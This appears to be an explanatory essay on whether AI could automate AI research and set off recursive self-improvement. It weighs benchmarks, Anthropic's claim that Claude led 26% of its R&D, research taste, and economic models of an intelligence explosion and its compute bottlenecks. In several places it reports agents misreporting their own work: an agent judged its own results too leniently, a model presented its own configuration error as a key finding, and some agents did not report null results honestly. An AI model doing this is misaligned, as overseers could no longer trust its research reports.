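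The authors gave the two AI papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was good. The agent ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, wrote a decent literature review, caught its own fabrications and did not reward hack. It also made some modest findings. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little. It left a lot of its time and compute unused.

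The agent's unused compute suggests that more chips alone would not have helped. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a May 2026 study of agents that write whole papers, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. But two papers are a small sample, and an author who has spent months on a question may undervalue a different approach. Some researchers also blamed the harness for giving the agent too little guidance, and Kapoor's team is still improving it.

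The low scores contrast with the success of the AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that takes a project from idea to finished paper. One of three papers it submitted to a conference workshop scored high enough for acceptance. That test was less demanding, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions and busy reviewers have much less time to find a paper's weaknesses than someone who has worked on the same question.

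### What it means to lead 26% of the work

Tests like these can't show how much AI contributes to everyday research, where people can step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, presents an index meant to measure this, along with figures on the oversight of agents and the use of compute. The index is the source of the estimate that Claude "led" about 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading corresponds to AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, and none of the work had reached AL5, at which no human takes part.

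IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other internal documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude assigned the automation level.

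Weighting tasks by human time is a sensible way to measure how much labour AI replaces. It measures influence less well, because an hour spent deciding which project to stop counts for a fortieth as much as a week of debugging. Decisions made in conversation may also leave fewer records than code does, so the sample may contain too few of them.

Claude at least "collaborated" on more than 90% of the work. It led 26%, so on at least 64% it contributed substantially while a person was still in charge.

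The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because the index uses a threshold. If Claude was almost good enough to lead many kinds of task in February, a modest improvement could have pushed them all over the threshold by August without making Claude 26 times as useful. For the same reason, we can infer little from the absence of work at AL5 about how soon some will reach that level.

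Another weakness is that Claude did so much of the rating. The separate judge may share the first Claude's errors, such as crediting Claude with a plan that an engineer had explained to it out loud. An easy check would be to take a random sample of the tasks and ask the people who did them to rate them. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures, which should help.

OpenAI's data is more directly relevant to the choice of goals, but it is easy to misread. OpenAI sorted its agents' tokens by type of work. In January, research and infrastructure code was the largest category. By August, technical help and monitoring had grown noticeably, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction.

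That fits with people still doing the planning, but the measure would look much the same if agents did it, because a plan is much shorter than the work it leads to. If an agent wrote a 2,000-token research plan and other agents produced two million tokens of code and analysis from it, planning would make up about 0.1% of the output, even though an agent had made every important decision. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

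### Is research taste a lasting human advantage?

Research taste is skill at choosing which problems, experiments and results deserve effort. Anthropic lists it as an area where people have the advantage "for now". Some researchers expect that advantage to last, and Anthropic concedes that they could be right. More compute and data might not give AI the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case AI would need a new idea as important as the transformer.

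Epoch AI found signs of this weakness when it tested models on its staff's work, which includes planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

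Hong and colleagues point out that a person who handed in work of this quality would have to redo it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November update in which two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, also fell short of the employee standard.

Some people doubt that a lack of taste will hold AI back. Anthropic and Clark both argue that research doesn't need much taste, since most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks.

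This is probably right about how most progress happens, but ordinary progress also involves choosing, because a company can't test every fix at full scale. A frontier company can cheaply test a thousand ideas for 10 GPU-hours each, but testing them for a million GPU-hours each would cost $2 billion, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. That is about a fifth of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Taste therefore matters much more in choosing large tests than small ones. It may also be getting more valuable as researchers have more results to choose from when deciding what to test at a larger scale. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025.

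The other reply is that taste is one more skill for AI to learn. Anthropic notes that models once couldn't explain jokes, reason about what other people believe or solve linguistic riddles, and then learned to. In Anthropic's test of next steps in research, the newest Claude also did better than older ones, though it still rarely improved on a researcher who was doing well.

The comparison with jokes is weaker than it sounds because the internet is full of jokes and explanations of them, but has few records of research decisions and how they turned out, especially bad decisions. AI companies have such records of their own work. They could show a model thousands of proposed experiments and reward it for predicting the results accurately. This seems a plausible way to teach taste in small experiments, though the largest training runs are too rare to provide many examples. But human researchers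 also learn their taste from fairly few projects, so a shortage of examples doesn't prove that AI can't learn it.

### Proofs and experiments

In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematics problems that generations of mathematicians had worked on without success. This is strong evidence against the claim that AI can only recombine what people already know. In May, Clark thought AI had not yet shown much of the creativity that automated research probably needs, but that view is much harder to defend now, at least for mathematics.

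How much this implies for AI research depends on how similar AI research is to mathematics. Both require long chains of reasoning, and in both it helps to notice that a method from one area will work in another. But people had chosen the famous problems and stated them exactly long before any AI attempted them. A proof of one therefore shows that AI can reach a very difficult goal, but is little evidence of whether AI would have chosen a good goal itself.

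Checking is also very different. A proof that passes a proof checker is right, and it stays right on any computer. A training technique may work on a small model and fail on a large one, and even the small test has random error. Let g be the share of new ideas that really work, h the chance that a working idea passes its test, and f the chance that a useless one passes. Then

share of passing ideas that work = g·h / (g·h + (1 − g)·f).

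If 1% of an AI's ideas work, and a test passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest, only 14% of the ideas that pass will work. If better taste raises the share of working ideas to 10%, the figure rises to 64%. A perfect checker passes no useless ideas, so every idea that passes works, however poor the AI's taste. In mathematics, bad taste wastes attempts, while in AI research it also adds false results to the record, as it did in InnovationEval.

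However, exact checking doesn't guarantee a surge of discoveries. In August 2026, METR collected public data on how fast people and AI were making discoveries. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp acceleration for security flaws in software, some acceleration for mathematical results and no dramatic change for optimisations, even though a computer can usually score an optimisation. These are loose observations, and some of the year's biggest proofs came later. AI companies may also have found optimisations that they haven't published. Still, improving algorithms is more like AI research than proving theorems is, so the slower progress on optimisations is a reason not to treat the proofs as a sign of how AI will do at AI research.

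### Letting AI pick some of the experiments

OpenRSI, an open research group, is preparing larger tests of whole projects, in which agents try to improve on the methods people used to train real models. The largest would use 20,864 H100-hours per run, about seven times what each model had in InnovationEval. A fixed program will score the results, so the tasks will test whether agents can reach a demanding goal, but not whether they can choose one.

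InnovationEval would be far more informative with a few dozen target techniques, several runs per model and human researchers working with the same budget. It should also include some problems that have no good solution, to test whether an agent will try hard and then report that it found nothing, a kind of honesty that neither Fable 5 nor Sol showed.

Data from inside the companies will help too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as how researchers divide their time, because benchmarks may not reflect what happens in practice. If researchers spent a growing share of their time choosing experiments and progress stopped accelerating, taste would be the likely bottleneck. But such data can be ambiguous even to people with access to it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.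 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that public models' abilities are also getting harder to measure.

A company could test an AI's research taste with a randomised trial. It would collect several hundred proposals for small experiments, have experienced researchers choose some and the AI choose others, and pick a third group at random. The same agents would run all the selected experiments without knowing who had chosen which, and the company would compare the gains per GPU-hour. If the AI's choices did no better than the random ones, its taste would be of no use for choosing such experiments. If they did as well as the researchers' choices, people could stop making that kind of decision.

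Suppose that 30% of the researchers' choices lead to an improvement and 20% of the AI's do. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 300 experiments in each group, by the rule of thumb 16 × (σ/δ)². A frontier company could run that many small experiments fairly quickly. If it can do only four of its largest training runs a year, however, the 600 needed to compare just the researchers with the AI would take 150 years. Companies will have to decide whether to trust AI with choices about their largest runs based on evidence from much smaller runs.

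## Do the gains compound?

Even if AI learned to do every part of the research, including choosing the largest experiments, progress could still slow, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. For the gains to compound, each one has to add enough research effort to find the next. Good's argument is missing this premise. Economists already had equations for a similar problem, the growth of technology in a whole economy, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion use them.

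### Replacing researchers with chips

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, L is the number of researchers and δ sets how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to A every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Whenever β is above zero, the percentage growth from a fixed team falls towards zero, so the economy in Jones's model keeps growing only because it keeps adding researchers.

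An AI company could add them without hiring anyone. In the version that Ord sets out, A is the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research work each unit of compute yields. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is compute times efficiency, L = C·A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ · (C·A)^λ · A^(1−β) = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

If the company's compute stays fixed, everything in front of the last term is a constant, k, and the equation becomes

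dA/dt = k · A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β.

The exponent r is the returns parameter. It is above 1 when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra labour from better AI outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress speeds up. When r is exactly 1, efficiency grows by a steady percentage, and when r is below 1, that percentage shrinks over time.

Suppose that A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50% a year, so k is 0.5.

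| r | A after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 32 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 32 | Unbounded |

In the last row, A = 1/(1 − 0.1t)⁵, which reaches 100,000 after nine years and grows to infinity as t approaches ten. Most people who use such equations, including Solomonoff, expect them to stop being accurate before that point.

The second column matters more in practice. After two years the three cases differ by less than the error in most measurements of AI efficiency, so a company could be well into the process and still be unable to tell whether it will explode or fade.

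The model also describes less than the phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no smarter. When A rises from 1 to 32, the same chips can run 32 times as many copies of the same researcher. Ord calls this a labour explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the model oddly implies a company with enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter. But he says even unlimited compute might not produce good results in fields where there is no way to score the answers.

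### Improvement comes in steps

Jones's equation treats improvement as continuous, with every gain feeding back into research immediately. In reality, each cycle of improvement takes time. Ord calls this time the generation time and shows that it changes what kind of growth is possible.

Take the explosive case, with r = 1.2, but let the company put its gains to use only once a year:

A(next year) = A + 0.5 · A^1.2

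After ten years A is about 370, whereas in the continuous version it had become infinite by then. If the company updates every six months and gains half as much per update, A reaches about 2,400. In both cases A still grows faster than exponentially, because the percentage gain rises at every step. But A stays finite, because a finite number of finite steps has a finite total.

An infinite rise therefore needs two things. The rounds must shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period, as they do in Solomonoff's model, where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The gains must also add up without limit, although each one may be small. Easily meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In Ord's example, the nth round of a loop takes 1/n of a year. These rounds don't shorten fast enough, so there is no infinite rise even if each one multiplies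 A by an astronomical factor. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, adding only 1/n to A in that round is enough.

Nobody expects generation times to approach zero. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but the harness is a small part of what makes AI good at research, and improvements to it would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while automation shortened generation times, continue exponentially at a much faster rate once they could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

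This makes an infinite rise less likely, but it doesn't make RSI safe. Even without an explosion, a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress every year.

### What past progress implies about r

Most published estimates are of the ratio λ/β, which researchers confusingly also call r. This ratio and r as used here are always on the same side of 1, since r − 1 = β × (λ/β − 1), but they are equal only if β is 1 or both are 1. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once.

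Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues from such evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) and *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) also give estimates. Ege Erdil and colleagues made an earlier estimate from computer chess. Tadepalli collects these estimates and adds a new one.

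| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Doubling times compared with growth in research inputs | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
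| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five central values are above 1, which is evidence for an explosion, but only one range lies wholly above 1. Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently companies train models, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently companies run them. Chan and colleagues point out that compute grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent gains from better software may have come from more chips. That would make the ratio too high for a loop running on fixed compute. Leaving out post-training and better harnesses could make it too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which could make their ratio too high or too low, depending on which fields they counted.

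Chan and colleagues' forecast of a tenfold speedup in progress within about a year and a half of full automation uses Ho and Whitfill's averages of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give r = 1.39. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes about 76% as long as the one before. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, r is about 1.28 and the tenfold speedup still happens, but takes about 23 months instead of 17.

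The time each generation takes is a harder problem for this scenario. At ten times today's pace, efficiency would double about every two weeks. If each round needed a three-month training run, it would have to make AI about a hundred times as efficient to keep up that pace. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving one model through post-training, or by shortening training runs, but they say it is unclear how far either could go.

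Davidson and Houlden's forecast allows for much of this uncertainty. They thought an explosion would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their "years of progress" include gains from growing compute as well as from software, so achieving three of them through software alone would take more than three years' worth of ordinary software progress.

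### Can better thinking replace experiments?

The model so far has only one input, labour, but research also needs chips for experiments. Researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips by designing experiments more carefully, or by testing ideas on small models and rejecting the bad ones. But if an idea has to be tested at close to full scale, adding researchers mostly makes the queue for chips longer.

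Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula combines experimental compute, K, with labour, L. With equal weights for simplicity, it is

research effort = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

If σ is 1 or more, effort keeps growing as long as labour does. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on it. Starting from K = L = 1, unlimited labour can raise effort only to ½^(1/ρ):

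| σ | ρ | Highest possible speedup from labour alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 times |
| 1 or more | 0 or more | No ceiling |

This is the argument that scarce compute would stop the loop. Davidson works through the third row in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and finds that an unlimited supply of "superintelligent God-like AIs" would speed up software progress about 30 times. That ceiling rules out runaway growth, but it would still allow a year's progress in about twelve days. Scarce compute is therefore a reason to dismiss the danger only if σ is well below 0.83, not just below 1.

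Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from what companies buy. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by buying much more compute per employee, the two are easy to substitute for each other. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour could readily replace compute.

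Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ using the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company could run, instead of its total compute. Such experiments take far more compute than they used to because frontier models have grown so much. The new estimate of σ was about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Each result rests on 27 data points, one per company per year. The researchers also had to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, which keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The figure of a third is also doubtful, since Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

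In Whitfill and Wu's model, an explosion with σ below 1 requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology improves. They find this implausible because, if it were true, human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

But the model holds the amount of experimentation fixed while AI labour grows, and better software could also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments they can run, research effort doubles whatever σ is, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues explain that this reply fails if experiments have to keep pace with frontier models. More efficient software then reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier training run in the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't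 change.

Much of the compute dispute is therefore about how small a useful experiment can be. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might get better at this. But many methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, and no published data shows how often automated researchers could predict which ones will fail.

### Gains that depended on bigger computers

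Scarce compute could also limit the loop because some of the best ideas in AI help little without a lot of compute. The transformer, for example, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured how common this is by retraining older designs with and without certain innovations. According to Tadepalli's summary, they accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The other changes multiplied efficiency by about 2.6 in eleven years, or roughly 9% a year. If only those changes would have happened without growing compute, Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.1, and the loop would die out.

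Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version in a formula. If A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, then

capability = min(A, T) · T.

With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the company has more chips.

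They also give the best reply, which is that researchers may have found so many ideas that need large computers because they expected to have larger ones every year. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed compute would have reason to look for ideas that need less, as academic labs with few chips already do. This is plausible, but history offers little evidence of how many such ideas exist. According to Genewein and colleagues, compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so the leading companies have never had to work for long without more of it.

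AI companies would probably keep adding computing power during an intelligence explosion too. If better AI brings in more revenue, companies can buy more chips, which make still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fullest model, and show that it could sustain an acceleration even where software alone would fall short. The loop is slower than software improvement because chips and data centres take time to build. Local opposition can also block construction, as it did for at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

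### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in people or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and avoid the term RSI in their models because people use it in so many ways. They draw the process as a diagram of arrows and give each arrow an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

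Their baseline diagram has two loops. Better algorithms directly affect how hard the next ones are to find, and they also make models more capable, which helps find the next ones. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. For instance, suppose the direct effect is 0.3, 1% better algorithms make a model 0.8% more capable, and a 1% more capable model speeds up discovery by 0.9%. The total is 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.02, which is just enough. If the last figure were 0.8%, the total would be 0.94 and growth would slow down, so a small change in any of these effects can determine whether acceleration sustains itself.

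To put in real numbers, they rearrange the condition into three factors that have to multiply to more than 1:

1. The return to research, which is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so this is 1.
2. The increase in research effort when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
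3. The rise in that index when algorithms improve. An efficiency gain of about 2.7 times adds roughly 6.5 points.

The second factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

For a rough comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use Anthropic's staff survey, in which people reported producing about four times as much with AI. Models had improved by 16 points since coding agents arrived in early 2025, when AI gave no clear speedup. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), well below 15%. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

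That conclusion depends heavily on the first factor. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that modern models' algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which would lower the threshold to around 9%. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold, which would lower it to about 7%, below their figure for Anthropic. But if AI has less than doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, as the company estimated in August, the gain is at most about 4% a point, which is below even the lowest threshold.

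An average over 16 points can also obscure a recent change. If the speedup's whole rise from two to four times had come in the last four points, each of those points would have increased it by 19%. So the calculation is some evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hadn't begun by mid-2026, but it is of little use for predicting 2027.

In a July note for METR, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They saw several reasons why an acceleration might die out, but didn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

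One measurement in the paper suggests that the loop is still weak. METR paid for agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, and compared them with human contributors, whose work costs about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Recursive Superintelligence's record on a NanoGPT speedrun suggests that a more elaborate research system can get further.

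### When AI speeds up only some of the parts

AI doesn't improve every part of the work at once, which complicates all of this. If it makes one of two equally expensive parts of training almost free, the total cost falls by at most half, a limit known as Amdahl's law. Progress can look like the start of an explosion while that part is improving, and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. The spurts are shortest for parts with little room to improve, such as kernels that already use much of a chip's speed.

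They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress could accelerate in skills such as coding, mathematics and optimisation while models improved much more slowly at other work. This narrow acceleration would still matter a great deal for computer security, but it might not speed up the economy.

Tadepalli models partial automation of the research itself. He separates capability, the share α of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, which determines how much AI labour the chips supply. If L is the number of human researchers and X is the AI labour, counted as an equivalent number of researchers, then total research effort can exceed neither

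L + X nor L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Here σ measures how far progress on one research task can replace progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI can do 90% of the tasks, but the company's chips supply the work of only another 1,000 researchers, research effort can at most double. If the chips supply the work of a million researchers but AI can do only half the tasks, effort can rise at most about sixfold. Amdahl's law is the strictest case, in which progress on one task can't replace progress on any other.

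An explosion requires both limits to rise quickly enough, so it depends on the slower one. Tadepalli finds that efficiency doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the minimum of 1 required. The equivalent figure for capability is 3.45. When he varied the inputs over the range of published estimates, both limits rose quickly enough in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He stresses that the 49% figure is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency was the slower limit in 80% of cases.

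The capability figure may be too favourable. It is based on METR's time horizon, with the assumption that AI can do every research task shorter than the horizon and none that are longer. On that assumption, a decision that takes an hour, such as which project to stop, would have been automated long ago, but people still make such decisions. If the tasks that resist automation are hard for reasons other than length, capability could be the limit after all. Tadepalli's model also leaves out experimental compute, and counts AI with better research taste than any human as only a gain in efficiency.

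### Measurements that could settle the dispute

AI companies hold nearly all the missing data. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in his model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. No explosions happened in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of cases in the fastest fifth.

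| What people disagree about | What a company could measure |
|---|---|
| Whether AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of ideas | The yearly fall in compute needed to train and run a model of fixed ability, and spending on people, experiments and agents |
| Whether improvements depend on growing compute | The same fall, at several sizes of model |
| How much a better model adds to research | Output on similar projects with successive models |
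| How quickly the loop can turn | Generation times for pretraining and post-training |
| Whether labour can replace experiments | Progress by teams with extra researchers, extra chips or both |

Ord wants frontier companies to report their generation times, which would take little effort. He also warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove what will happen later, because returns that are high now may fall and low ones may rise. Repeated measurements would at least show whether returns are rising or falling.

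The last row requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly giving teams different amounts of labour and compute. Cheaper options would be to use agents as the extra labour, or to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the labour would probably not be enough to tell the two values of σ apart. In the formula with equal weights, it multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.47 if σ is 2.58, and few companies could measure their research progress precisely enough to detect the difference. Ten times the labour multiplies research effort by 1.8 if σ is 0.5 and by 4.6 if σ is 2.58. A company could not hire ten times as many researchers for a trial, but it could give some teams ten times as many agents, hold their experimental compute fixed, and measure how much faster they improve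 a model.
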